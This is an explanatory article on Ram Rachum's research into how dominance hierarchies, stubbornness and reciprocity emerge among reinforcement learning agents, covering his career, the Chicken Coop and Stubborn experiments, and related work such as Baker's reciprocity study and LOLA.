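# Ram Rachum on dominance, stubbornness and reciprocity among reinforcement learning agents

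## Ram Rachum's path to AI safety and the ideas his experiments use

Ram Rachum is an Israeli researcher who studies how social behaviour arises among artificial agents that learn by trial and error. He worked as a Python programmer for more than a decade before turning to full-time research in 2022. His main results come from two papers. *Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023) presents a small game in which two agents with identical interests still disagree. *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024) shows that learning agents form pecking orders that nobody programmed into them. In *Can AI agents learn to be good?*, Rachum says he aims to elicit social behaviour in such agents and use it for AI safety. He names three goals: alignment (getting AI systems to act according to human intentions or values), interpretability (enabling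 people to understand what a system is doing and why) and corrigibility (a system's readiness to be corrected or stopped by people).

### From Python tools to learning agents

Rachum became a professional developer in 2009. His biography page lists his open-source projects, including PySnooper, a simple debugging tool for Python, and PythonTurtle, a program for teaching children Python that more than 100,000 people have downloaded. Rachum recalled in his EuroPython profile, *Ram Rachum*, that PySnooper became a hit overnight and reached the top of Hacker News, a news site popular with programmers. He has also contributed code to Python itself and to Django, a toolkit for building websites, and is a Fellow of the Python Software Foundation.

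In the slides for his talk *Using machine learning to understand our society*, Rachum traces his interest in game theory to 2006, when he learned about repeated games from Robert Aumann, the Nobel laureate in economics. Between 2009 and 2011 he ran experiments with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and in 2019 he tried his first experiments with several learning agents. On 7 January 2021, in a message titled *Research into social behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma?*, he asked a mailing list of reinforcement learning researchers whether anyone had studied how social behaviour emerges when groups of agents play the repeated game. That same month Edgar Duéñez-Guzmán, a research engineer at DeepMind, began to mentor him. Rachum left Google in 2022 and started full-time research that March.

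AI safety was still a secondary aim. The slides, which date from about then, open with the aim of using machine learning "to answer big questions about human culture". They list a path to safe artificial general intelligence second among the uses, after a better understanding of how people cooperate on problems such as global warming. The emphasis shifted over the following summer, when Rachum attended an alignment summer school in Prague. He noticed that alignment researchers were trying to prevent a disaster that had never happened and so had very little data. In his *Research update* of August 2022, he proposed to supply some, reasoning that if an agent learned to treat others well when they treated it well, that would be a small, observable case of moral values emerging in an AI system.

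Rachum's paper *Fruit Slots: Experimenting with an Autocurriculum of Implicit Communication in Reinforcement Learning Agents* came out in 2022. An autocurriculum is a series of learned behaviours in which each stage depends on the one before. That October, he won the Outstanding Poster award at the AI Safety Israel Conference in Haifa for a poster on producing aligned AI from social dilemmas, as he reported in his next *Research update* (2022).

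Funding was harder to find. In September 2022 Rachum asked the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker in the effective altruism movement, for $45,000 for six months of work. He wrote in a *Research update* (2022) that the fund turned him down two weeks later without giving reasons. The manager of another foundation wanted him to find an academic affiliation first, reasoning that readers might take an "independent researcher" less seriously. He eventually received a grant from the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER), an Israeli foundation whose founder, David Manheim, had organised the Haifa conference. Rachum announced the grant in a *Research update* (2023) after a year of looking for a sponsor. It ran from April to October 2023, and both main papers acknowledge ALTER's support.

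His affiliation changes from one document to the next. On the 2023 paper he gave it as Bar-Ilan University, where his co-author Reuth Mirsky was working on a robot guide dog. He signed the January 2024 paper as an independent researcher, although Mirsky, again a co-author, was still at Bar-Ilan. His home page, which is undated but later than both papers, describes him as an affiliate of the GOLD lab, Mirsky's group, by then at Tufts University. In a *Research update* (2024), Rachum wrote that the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, had accepted him in November 2024 as an intern under Cam Allen, a postdoctoral researcher there. He planned to be there from May to September 2025. On his home page he thanks four bodies for "funding / fellowships / internships": ALTER, CHAI, the Future of Life Institute and Nonlinear. He does not specify which kind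 of support each of the last two gave.

Rachum wrote in a *Research update* (2025) that by January 2025 he was trying to get agents to form teams. That year he and Manheim published *A Conservative Vision for AI Alignment*, a sequence of three posts on the forum LessWrong. His most recent project began when his agents failed to reciprocate and he developed a method for finding out why, which he calls Experience Breakdown. In his *Research update* of January 2026, he planned to submit a paper on it to that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference. A month later he reported in another *Research update* (2026) that he had paused most of his freelance work for the evaluation and safety organisations EquiStamp, METR and Redwood Research to finish the paper. He had also widened its subject to the general problem of explaining a pattern in an agent's behaviour, such as a robot's limp, whereas existing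 methods explain single actions or everything the agent has learned.

### What one agent learns

Most machine learning trains a program on inputs paired with correct outputs. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an *agent* instead learns from a number, the *reward*, which it receives after observing its surroundings and picking an action. Its *policy* is the rule that links what it observes to the actions it is likely to take. In Rachum's two main papers, a neural network holds the policy, and learning adjusts the network's numerical weights so that the agent receives more reward.

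One example in his slides is an agent in an orchard that gets a reward for each apple it eats. At first it wanders at random. Then it discovers apples and learns to eat every one it can reach. But a stripped tree dies and provides no more reward, so after more training the agent leaves some apples on the branch. It learns this restraint because it earns more reward that way, without any programmer writing a rule about conservation.

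This takes hundreds of small learning steps. Rachum's August 2022 update describes a DeepMind paper on "policy churn", in which Tom Schaul, Georg Ostrovski and colleagues measured how much an agent's policy changes at each step. Researchers had expected a change of about 0.01 per cent, but the measured change was about 10 per cent, most of which had little effect on performance.

The agents in both main papers learn through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm. After each batch of play, PPO makes an action more probable if it brought more reward than predicted and less probable if it brought less. It limits each update by giving no further credit for moving an action's probability more than a fixed fraction away from its old value. Rachum and colleagues set that fraction at 30 per cent in the dominance experiments.

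Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that an agent will find the best policy. In one of Rachum's experiments from October 2022, a "predator" agent on a circular track earned reward for staying close to any of several "prey" agents. It ran past two of them to reach its usual target, though all gave the same reward. The agent had reached a local maximum, where chasing one fixed target worked well enough and any small change to that habit seemed to make things worse before it could make them better. Many researchers would try to fix this, but Rachum decided to study it, since people also live by habits that are merely good enough and still form societies.

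### Several agents learning at once

In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), each agent's reward depends on what the others do, and the others are learning too. A policy that once brought high rewards may stop doing so because another agent has changed its behavior. When several agents share the orchard, an agent no longer benefits from leaving apples on the tree, because another agent eats them.

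Rachum's simplest demonstration is a game he calls musical chairs, which he described in the October 2022 update. Five agents each choose one of five chairs. An agent alone on its chair gets 1 point, two agents on the same chair get half a point each, three get a third, and so on. The agents cannot communicate or see where the others sit, and each finds out only its own score.

Every occupied chair gives one point in total, so the group's score is the number of chairs in use. Five agents choosing at random occupy 5 × (1 − 0.8⁵) ≈ 3.36 chairs on average, or 67.2 per cent of the maximum. The first games averaged 336 points out of a possible 500, the same percentage, so the agents began by guessing. The average then rose to 380, to 490 and finally to 500, when every agent had its own regular chair.

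How the agents got there matters more for the later experiments than their final score. One agent leaned towards chair 2 between the 20th and 40th rounds of training, gave it up (probably because another agent had a stronger preference for it) and settled on chair 1 at around the 80th. Once any agent strongly prefers a chair, all the others do better elsewhere, and their staying away makes that preference even more rewarding. Small accidents early in training thus become a lasting convention, though nothing about chair 1 suited that agent in particular.

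### Social dilemmas and Nash equilibria

In musical chairs everybody can have the top reward at the same time. A *social dilemma* is a situation in which what pays each agent separately leaves the group worse off. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. With the rewards from Rachum's slides it looks like this, the first number in each pair going to player A:

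| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 1, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −1 by defecting and −2 by cooperating. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B. So both defect and get −1 each, when they could each have got 1 by cooperating. DeepMind (2017) used this paradox to define a social dilemma in an article about its research on learning agents.

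Mutual defection is also the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. Agents that each learn to raise their own reward can therefore easily get stuck in such an equilibrium, whether or not its outcome is good.

Other games have more than one equilibrium. Musical chairs has 120 in which every agent sticks to one chair, one for each way of seating five agents on five chairs, and all of them give every agent the same reward. In Chicken, the game on which Rachum built the dominance experiments, each equilibrium favors one player. Each of two players chooses *hawk* or *dove*. A player does best as a hawk against a dove, next best when both play dove, worse as a dove against a hawk, and worst when both play hawk. In a *Research update* (2023), Rachum explained how Chicken differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma using two pressures,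 greed, which tempts a player to defect against a cooperator, and fear, which pushes it to defect against a defector. Chicken has only greed, because a player facing a hawk does better to play dove. This produces two stable equilibria, one in which A plays hawk and B plays dove, and one in which they do the reverse.

The agents therefore have to settle on one of the two arrangements, which, unlike the chairs, are not equally good for everyone. The agent that plays dove earns less than its partner for as long as the arrangement lasts, and even less if it protests by playing hawk.

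### Lessons from animal and human societies

Rachum says his strategy is to borrow findings about how animals and people live together and try them out on AI agents. Researchers had long used simulated agents to understand animals, and he mostly does the reverse. He hopes that evolution and history have already produced arrangements that let self-interested individuals live together, and that some of these will work for software.

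He places the work within cooperative AI, the field that studies how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. He began attending the Cooperative AI Foundation's seminars in his first months as a researcher, and its summer school accepted him in 2023. In one seminar, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield argued that norms hold up better when third parties enforce them, so that a whole group shuns someone it has seen behave badly and the victim does not have to act alone. Rachum wrote in a *Research update* (2022) that he had resisted the idea at first but had come to see its advantages. His home page also mentions "multipolar" AI, meaning a future with many powerful AI systems and no single dominant one. The approach has most to offer in that future, since a lone system has no society of peers to learn from.

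Other researchers had given learning agents versions of human institutions, including voting, auctions, bargaining and reputation systems. Rachum and colleagues call these "cerebral and centralized" and chose the dominance hierarchy, a far older arrangement that hens maintain without a central authority. Rachum knew that whether a pecking order among agents would make AI safer was a separate question. In February 2023, while the first Chicken experiments were running, he wrote that they felt profound to him but that he had not yet connected them well enough to his long-term goals.

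## How a pecking order forms among learning agents

The animal research that Rachum drew on began with hens. Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe was ten when he started recording which of his chickens pecked which. Some hens pecked all the others, some were pecked by everyone, and he could rank the rest in between. The review *The centennial of the pecking order* traces the term "pecking order" to his 1922 account of these observations. Biologists now say that two animals have a *dominance relationship* when one usually escalates conflicts and takes the food or the mate while the other usually yields, which spares both of them injuries.

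In their 2024 paper, Rachum and colleagues defined these terms as quantities that a program can compute. An agent's *aggressiveness* is the share of encounters in which it plays hawk. The *rapport* between two agents is the size of the difference between their aggressiveness in games against each other. Despite its name, rapport measures inequality, and two agents that play hawk equally often against each other have a rapport of zero. If the rapport exceeds 0.55, the pair has a dominance relationship and the more aggressive agent is dominant. For example, an agent that plays hawk 90 per cent of the time dominates a partner that does so 20 per cent of the time, because their rapport is 0.7. If the rates were 70 and 30 per cent, the rapport would be 0.4, which is too low for dominance.

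A *dominance hierarchy* is the set of all these relationships, with an arrow from the dominant agent to the subordinate one in each pair. It is linear if it contains no cycles, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

### Chicken Coop

The game that Rachum and colleagues built, Chicken Coop, extends Chicken from two players to a group. In each episode the program sorts six agents into three random pairs, and each pair plays a single round. An agent sees only a number that identifies its opponent. It can't watch the other pairs or look up what happened last time, so the past affects its behaviour only through what training has done to its network. The rewards are as follows, with A's first:

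| | B plays dove | B plays hawk |
|---|---|---|
| **A plays dove** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **A plays hawk** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

Suppose B plays hawk with probability *q*. A's expected payoff is 5(1 − *q*) − 10*q*, or 5 − 15*q*, if it plays hawk, and −2*q* if it plays dove. The two are equal when *q* is 5/13, about 38 per cent. A does better as a hawk below that level and as a dove above it.

Two agents that both played hawk exactly 38 per cent of the time would have no reason to change, but the balance is unstable. If A happens to play hawk slightly more often, B gets more reward by yielding. As B yields more, playing hawk becomes even more rewarding for A. The pair ends up in one of Chicken's two stable equilibria, and a chance difference early on can decide which one.

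With these rewards, dominance is better for the group than mutual restraint, because a settled pair earns 5 − 2 = 3 points between them and two doves earn nothing. An agent that dominates *k* of its five opponents averages (7*k* − 10)/5 points a game, which is 5 at the top of a linear order and −2 at the bottom. If everyone instead played hawk 38 per cent of the time, each agent would average −0.77, so only the lowest agent is worse off in the hierarchy and the other five are better off. Taking turns would give everyone 1.5, but an agent that sees only its opponent's number cannot tell whose turn it is.

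### Three hundred populations

Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations of six agents. Each agent had its own neural network and played only against members of its own population. The networks updated after every 512 episodes, in which an agent played each opponent about a hundred times.

In the sample populations that the paper plots, the agents' aggressiveness settled at roughly evenly spaced levels between 0 and 1. A pecking order should produce this pattern, because an agent that dominates *k* of its five opponents plays hawk in about *k*/5 of its games. (The paper gives the fraction as *k*/6, but an agent has only five opponents.) Which agent settled at which level varied between populations. The 300 populations produced 248 distinct hierarchies, none of which appeared in more than three populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle. In one of those, agent 4 dominated everyone,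 agents 0 and 2 held the two lowest places, and agents 1, 3 and 5 formed a cycle in which each dominated one of the other two.

The small number of cycles is surprising, as a calculation not in the paper shows. Six agents make 15 pairs, and each pair can settle either way, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible hierarchies. Only 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 720 of them, or 2.2 per cent, are linear. If each pair settled independently of the others, about five of the 248 hierarchies would be linear, but 231 were.

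The count of 248 is close to what chance would produce if only linear orders were possible: 300 random draws from the 720 linear orders would give about 246 different ones, while the same number from all 32,768 hierarchies would give about 299. The populations thus behaved much as if each had been assigned a linear order at random, with no agent number favoured for the top.

### Why the order is a line

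Something must connect what happens in one pair with what happens in the others, and it may be the single network each agent uses to respond to all five opponents. The link can't be strength, because the agents have none, or the sight of other agents' fights. When an agent is rewarded for playing hawk against one opponent, training adjusts weights in its network that also shape its responses to the other four, so it may become more hawkish in general. An agent that gets ahead early would then tend to win against other opponents too, and one that yields early would tend to keep yielding, which would sort the group into a linear hierarchy.

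Biologists have observed this pattern in many animals and call it the winner and loser effects. Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, built it explicitly into simulated animals. Part of each individual's tendency to attack is specific to the opponent and part is general, and through the general part, the outcome of one fight affects how the individual behaves towards its next opponent. In Chicken Coop, however, the shared network is only a conjectured explanation. Giving each agent a separate network for every opponent would test it directly. If the conjecture is right, the share of linear hierarchies should drop towards 2.2 per cent.

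### Recognising the opponent

Bill Tomlinson, a co-author of the 2024 paper, proposed in his 2002 doctoral thesis that agents must recognise whom they are facing to form social relationships. To test this, Rachum and colleagues varied how accurately each agent saw its opponent's number. At an accuracy of 0.7, for example, an agent saw the true number 70 per cent of the time and a random number otherwise. They trained 10 populations at each of 11 accuracy levels, from 0 to 1, and found that rapport rose with accuracy. Because they set the accuracy themselves, this is good evidence that recognition causes stronger dominance relationships.

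Agents can be unequal even if they can't recognize each other. With these rewards, a group in which two agents always play hawk and four always play dove is also in equilibrium. Each hawk meets the other hawk in one game out of five and averages 2 points, but would average −0.4 if it switched to dove. Each dove meets a hawk in two games out of five and averages −0.8, but would average −1 if it switched to hawk. Eight of the 15 pairs would have the largest possible rapport. Recognition makes middle ranks possible, where an agent has to play hawk against some opponents and dove against others.

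### Passing an order to newcomers

In the transmission experiment, Rachum and colleagues tested whether a hierarchy could persist after losing most of its members. They trained 10 populations until each had a stable order. They then moved zero to four randomly chosen agents from a population into a new group, filled the other places with untrained agents and trained the newcomers. They repeated this 30 times for each original population.

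Their measure, *fidelity*, is the share of relationships between newcomers that point the same way as those between the previous holders of the same numbers. It would be 50 per cent by chance. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, median fidelity was 80 per cent, or about five of the newcomers' six relationships.

At first sight this is puzzling, since neither experienced agent takes any part in a game between two newcomers. Suppose that the original order was linear and that the agents ranked second and fifth move to the new group. Each goes on treating every number as before:

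- The newcomer with the top agent's number finds that both experienced agents yield to it, and learns to play hawk against them.
- The newcomers with the third and fourth agents' numbers learn to yield to one experienced agent and play hawk against the other.
- The newcomer with the bottom agent's number learns to yield to both.

When newcomers then face each other, the one in top place leans towards hawk and the one in bottom place towards dove, so their relationship is likely to follow the old order. Only the newcomers in third and fourth place have had identical treatment, so either is equally likely to dominate the other.

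By a rough estimate, again not in the paper, this could account for the whole effect. Averaged over the 15 ways to choose two experienced agents from six, the experienced agents treat the two newcomers differently in three of the six newcomer pairs. If those pairs always settled in the old direction and the others were equally likely to settle either way, the mean fidelity would be 75 per cent and the median five relationships out of six, close to the reported figure.

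This explanation works only if lessons about one opponent carry over to others. If a newcomer learned about each opponent separately, the experienced agents could not influence how it treated other newcomers, and fidelity would stay at 50 per cent. The experiment is therefore evidence that some lessons carry over, although it doesn't show that they do so through the shared weights.

Rachum and colleagues suggest repeating the procedure indefinitely with new populations, so that the hierarchy no longer depends on any particular agents. But copying errors would accumulate. If each handover preserved 80 per cent of relationships and the errors were independent, agreement with the original order would drop to 68 per cent after two handovers and about 61 per cent after three.

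### Whether the agents enforce the order

The paper also describes every agent except the lowest-ranked one as an enforcer of the hierarchy. A subordinate that plays hawk usually loses 10 points because its opponent also plays hawk, and Rachum and colleagues interpret this loss as a punishment.

The rewards allow a simpler reading. Hawk earns 5 against an opponent that yields, and dove earns 0, so the dominant agent would play hawk even if nobody ever rebelled. It chooses at the same moment as its opponent and doesn't see earlier games, so it can't be responding to a rebellion or penalising an agent for how that agent treated somebody else. If a subordinate kept playing hawk more than 38 per cent of the time, the dominant agent would do better to give way. The subordinate's penalty is therefore a by-product of the dominant agent's best reply. Enforcement in human societies usually means much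 more than this, because people will punish a rule-breaker even at a loss to themselves.

The researchers used only PPO, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other algorithms. In preliminary experiments with higher learning rates, agents held a rank for some generations and then moved to another. Rachum and colleagues compare this to the rank changes that biologists see in animals, but it also means that the stability of the 300 main populations depends partly on how slowly the agents learned.

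### Comparisons with hens and mice

The paper's claim that its hierarchies resemble those of animals depends on two visual comparisons, with no statistical test of fit. The hen data come from *Networks never rest*, a study of aggression in three species by Chase, Coelho and colleagues, and include 14 groups of four white Leghorn hens observed for two days. Rachum and colleagues plotted the hens' average aggressiveness at each rank next to that of their agents, leaving out the populations with cycles. With those populations removed and the agents sorted by rank, the agents' plot descends in steps almost by definition. The tendency of both hens and agents to keep their positions, whether high or low, is a more telling similarity.

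The second comparison used 20 groups of 12 male mice, observed for 22 days, and 30 populations of 12 agents. Rachum and colleagues found that in both mice and agents, the top and bottom ranks were the most likely to be held by a single individual rather than by several tied in a cycle. But the researchers had chosen the learning rate that gave the closest match, which was 15 times the rate in the main experiment. Nearly any hierarchy with a few small cycles would also show this pattern. A cycle of three neighbours in a line of 12 can occupy ten positions. Only one of these includes the top rank, while three include any given rank from the third to the tenth.

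Animal hierarchies also vary more than Chicken Coop allows. The mouse study *A Social Network Approach* notes that groups of fewer than five or six mice in standard cages more often have one despot, with all the others subordinate. *Aggression heuristics underlie animal dominance hierarchies* (2018), a survey across species, found that 133 groups (77 per cent) simply directed aggression down the hierarchy. Another 38 (22 per cent) showed more selective patterns, such as bullying or concentrating on close competitors. Chicken Coop agents can't single anyone out, because the program chooses their opponents.

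### Earlier models: DomWorld and SocDom

Researchers had simulated pecking orders before 2024. In DomWorld, which the biologist Charlotte Hemelrijk developed in the 1990s, agents move around, gather in groups and fight others that come too close. Each agent has a score for fighting power, and its chance of winning a fight is its score divided by the sum of both agents' scores. After a fight, the winner's score rises and the loser's falls by the same amount, which is larger when the result was less expected. The agents follow these fixed rules and do not try to maximise a reward.

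van Haeringen and Hemelrijk (2022), in *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure*, compared DomWorld with real hens, also in 14 groups of four. They raised one setting, the intensity of aggression, until the simulated hierarchies were as linear as the hens', at about 98 per cent. The model then matched several patterns to which they had not tuned it. Runs of repeated attacks by one individual on another made up 52 per cent of fights in the model and 49 per cent in hens. It failed on others: the longest run was 17 attacks, compared with about 120 in hens. Linearity is also an easier target in small groups, since 37.5 per cent of the possible hierarchies among four animals are linear.

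Their study bears on a long dispute about why animal hierarchies are linear. One explanation is that animals differ beforehand in size or strength, and another is that each win or loss makes the next more likely. Lindquist and Chase, who had analysed the same behaviour in hens, argued that neither was sufficient and that hens must be aware of the hierarchy, for instance by watching others fight and inferring who outranks whom. The agents in Chicken Coop start with equal strength, occupy no space and never see another pair's game, yet their hierarchies are nearly always linear. Chicken Coop does not draw the conclusion, but linear hierarchies can therefore form without differences in strength, physical space or observation of others. Any of these may still matter in hens.

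SocDom, a model that Olof Leimar published in 2021, came closer to Rachum's work because its agents use reinforcement learning. In a later version, Leimar and Bshary simulated 2,000 groups of eight over thousands of generations. Individuals differed in fighting ability, suffered damage when they fought and passed on traits such as their learning rates. Stable hierarchies formed, and stronger individuals tended to rank higher. Most pairs settled their relationship in their first contest.

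Rachum and colleagues were not the first to find dominance among learning agents, and they acknowledge that SocDom's results resemble their own. Their contribution was a simpler model, which left out injuries, evolution and differences in strength, and used a standard algorithm with neural networks. SocDom helps explain why a particular animal ranks high, while Chicken Coop shows that a stable ranking can form even when no agent is stronger than the others. The experiment on passing the order to newcomers also departs from the aims of both earlier models, which were built to reproduce animal behaviour.

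### Hierarchies in later AI systems

Rachum and colleagues proposed applying reinforcement learning to groups of language-model agents so that the agents would develop their own hierarchies. Researchers have since found several kinds of inequality among AI agents, but under conditions quite different from Chicken Coop's.

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had pairs of models rate the sentiment of film reviews, see each other's ratings and then revise their own. When he told two copies of the same model that one was a "senior expert and team leader" and the other a "junior trainee", the junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59 per cent of trials and the senior in 24 per cent. The labels mattered less when the models differed in ability. The weaker model deferred in about 78 per cent of trials whichever label it had, and when it was labelled senior, both models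 deferred about equally often. Barkett tested how models respond to a rank that someone else assigns. A closer parallel to Chicken Coop would give them equal standing, a conflict of interest and many encounters to learn from.

In *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026), some agents were imitated more than others and kept that lead, though no one had assigned ranks. Each session had nine to 25 agents and lasted about an hour. The authors did not control for an agent's position on the shared canvas, its place in the sequence of prompts or the wording of its prompt, any of which could have given some agents their lead.

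In *Emergence of Hierarchies in Multi-Agent Self-Organizing Systems Pursuing a Joint Objective*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained three reinforcement learning agents to push a box together and measured how strongly each agent's actions depended on the state of the others. Depending on the initial network weights, either one agent led throughout or the lead changed as the task progressed. As in Chicken Coop, an arbitrary starting point influenced which agent ranked highest. But these agents shared a goal, so "hierarchy" here means influence over teammates, and the leader's position didn't put the others at a disadvantage.

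In *From Cooperation to Hierarchy*, Mao and Tino (2026) studied inherited differences instead. In their evolutionary simulation, more capable agents are more likely to lead a group and to have more offspring. Stable hierarchies appeared reliably only when mutations were large enough, while initial differences mainly affected the early stages.

Chicken Coop's ranks are arbitrary, but ranks among agents with distinct personalities may not be. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran a society of 50 language-model agents ten times, giving each agent the same written persona in every run. Some pairs formed lasting ties in several runs, more often than chance or the agents' general sociability would explain. When the researchers changed the personas or the underlying model, the pairs no longer recurred more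 often than sociability alone would predict. The study measured which agents kept talking to each other, but it did not measure which agents yielded to others.

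## Stubbornness and reciprocity between learning agents

A guide dog sometimes has to disobey its owner. If the owner orders it forward while a car is passing, the dog should block the way however much the owner pleads and pushes. Roboticists use the term *intelligent disobedience* for refusing an order because obeying it would harm the person who gave it. The owner can't see the car and the dog can't talk, so the owner can judge the danger only by pushing harder and finding out how long the dog resists.

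Rachum and colleagues built Stubborn to study conflicts between agents that want the same thing. A dog and its owner, for example, both want the owner to cross the street safely, but they clash when only one of them has seen a car coming. Two hens that fight over food, by contrast, want different things. On the page where they released the code, the researchers explain that they wanted to find out whether agents on the same side can learn to communicate important information by fighting.

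### One disagreement, turn by turn

The program draws a left reward and a right reward at random, each between 0 and 10. Each agent sees only its own estimates of these values, which contain random errors, and its partner's moves. Each turn, both agents pick a side at the same time. If they pick the same side, each receives the full value of that reward and the program draws two new ones. If they pick different sides, both get nothing and try again. An episode lasts 40 turns.

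Suppose the left reward is worth 4 and the right reward 8. Agent A estimates them at 7 and 5, so it prefers left. Agent B estimates them at 3 and 9, so it prefers right.

| Turn | A picks | B picks | Each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | right | 0 |
| 2 | left | right | 0 |
| 3 | right | right | 8 |

After two turns, A has some evidence that B sees a large gap in favour of right, and it gives way. If B had given way instead, each would have received 4. Either agent can end a disagreement at any time by switching, because if both switch on the same turn, the program picks one of the two rewards at random and gives it to both.

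Holding out loses a lot of points in this game, according to a calculation that is not in the paper. Two agents that always picked left would never disagree, and they would average 5 points a turn without looking at their estimates. Two agents with perfect information would average 6.67. A competent pair therefore loses at least 5 points when it wastes a turn. Even an agent that knew its partner would resist for exactly one more turn should hold out only if it expected its own choice to be worth over 5 points more than the other. The two choices actually differ by that much in only a quarter of draws.

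### How the agents responded to insistence

To measure stubbornness, Rachum and colleagues defined ζ(*n*, *d*) as the probability that an agent picks left when it estimates that left is worth *d* points more than right and, for the last *n* turns, it has picked left while its partner picked right. In the example, A's chance of insisting on turn 3 would be ζ(2, 2). The researchers calculated these probabilities by presenting the agents with constructed situations rather than waiting for each one to come up in play.

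They trained two agents, each with its own network, for 5,000 generations using PPO. They plotted ζ for a perceived gap of 5 points and for zero to four turns of disagreement. The longer one agent had insisted, the more likely the other was to yield, even though it estimated that it was giving up 5 points. The agents' reward, however, ended only slightly higher than it began.

Rachum and colleagues interpret this as agents learning to use a partner's stubbornness as a signal for making better choices. The results also fit a simpler explanation. The agents may have learned only that long disputes waste time and that switching ends them, without treating insistence as evidence about the rewards. Pairing an agent with a partner that holds out at random would test this, because an agent that yields only to save time would yield to this partner just as readily.

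The small rise in reward is a reason to prefer the simpler explanation. Under these rules, two agents choosing at random would average 3 points a turn, so a pair that learned only to pick left every time would raise its reward by two-thirds. Unless the agents started well above random play, they missed most of the possible gain.

Rachum and colleagues call these results preliminary and describe them as a single use case. They report one pair of agents and one gap size, with no comparison to agents that can't see their partner's moves. The results show that agents can learn to yield to insistence, but not how often this happens or whether it helps the pair choose better.

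An earlier version of the game was closer to the guide dog's situation. Each agent had a "handicap", a number that set how noisy its estimates of the rewards were, so an agent with a handicap of 2 had more accurate estimates than one with a handicap of 7. In one variant, the program drew new handicaps for every episode and showed each agent only its own. Rachum and colleagues hoped that the agents would reveal their handicaps through how stubbornly they behaved, and that the worse-informed one would then always defer, which would have benefited both. This did not happen, so the experiment failed to produce the behaviour that inspired it, in which the one who can see the danger gets its way.

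### How reciprocity differs from dominance

In *direct reciprocity*, A helps B because B has helped A. In *indirect reciprocity*, A helps B because B has a good reputation from its dealings with others. Either way, A's behaviour depends on what B has done, whereas a subordinate in a dominance relationship yields whether or not its partner has ever yielded to it.

One way to quantify the difference is to take the probability that an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and subtract the probability that it cooperates after its partner defects. *Tit-for-tat*, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, scores 1. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores 0. The agents in Chicken Coop could only have scored 0 because they never saw what an opponent had done before, which also prevented them from taking turns.

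In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, reciprocity makes cooperation more rewarding than defection. With the rewards from Rachum's slides, a player that always cooperates with a tit-for-tat partner earns 10 points over ten rounds. A player that always defects earns −7, with 2 points in the first round and −1 in each of the other nine.

Learning agents still tend to miss this. Rachum named "emergent reciprocity" as his short-term goal in the slides and complained that such agents "just don't get" tit-for-tat. The problem starts early in training, when an agent acts more or less at random and its next move doesn't depend on what its partner does. Defecting against such an agent gets a higher reward in every round, just as it does in a single game. Both agents therefore learn to defect, and neither meets a partner that would have made cooperation worthwhile.

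### The 2021 question and Baker's experiment

In his 2021 message to the mailing list, Rachum pointed out that tit-for-tat rewards and punishes one player at a time. He asked whether anyone had seen a whole group learn to reward or punish a player for how it had treated the group. He had programmed such a scenario about a decade earlier, but with hand-written rules instead of learning. One reader recommended a new paper by Bowen Baker of OpenAI.

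In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, Baker (2020) randomized how much agents shared in one another's rewards in each training episode and gave each agent only noisy information about these shares. An agent often could not tell whether it faced a friend or an enemy, so it had to judge by the other's behaviour.

Baker then tested the agents in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, with no shared rewards and no uncertainty. Agents that he had trained with shared rewards cooperated with each other, while those trained without them defected. The cooperative agents defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so they were not cooperating with everyone regardless of behavior. The pattern held on average over ten independent runs.

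To test indirect reciprocity, Baker used groups of three, in which two agents played while the third watched. He replaced one agent with a fixed program and kept the agent under test out of play until the last turn, when it played against the program. The agent defected much more often if it had watched the program defect against others. A harder test required an agent to keep track of both a cooperative player and a defector over several turns. It cooperated more with the cooperative player, by up to 60 per cent in some runs, though its performance was far from perfect.

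Rachum skimmed the paper the same day and called it a step in the right direction. He objected that sharing rewards "gently" coerced the agents into teams, and he wanted to see teams form with fewer "training wheels". The objection is fair, since Baker's agents were purely selfish only during the tests. Another reader, Mirco Musolesi, sent a paper of his own in which agents choose their partners. Rachum liked it but noted that the cooperation was still between pairs.

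In 2022 Rachum connected the subject to AI safety in a prize-winning poster, which he calls *Using Sequential Social Dilemmas to Produce Emergent Aligned AI*. In a sequential social dilemma, cooperating or defecting takes a series of actions instead of a single choice. DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation* describes one in which two agents collect apples and can use a beam to knock each other out of the game for a while. The agents coexisted peacefully when apples were plentiful and used the beam more as apples became scarce.

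### Opponent shaping

Ordinary learning agents treat other agents as part of their environment. In *opponent shaping*, an agent takes into account that the others are learning too and that its actions affect what they learn. The best-known method is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA).

Let V₁(θ₁, θ₂) be agent 1's expected reward when the two agents' networks have weights θ₁ and θ₂. An independent learner adjusts θ₁ to raise this value. A LOLA agent adjusts θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ is the learning step it expects agent 2 to take next. Because that step depends partly on θ₁, agent 1 can learn that returning cooperation leads agent 2 to cooperate more. LOLA agents learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, while independent learners don't.

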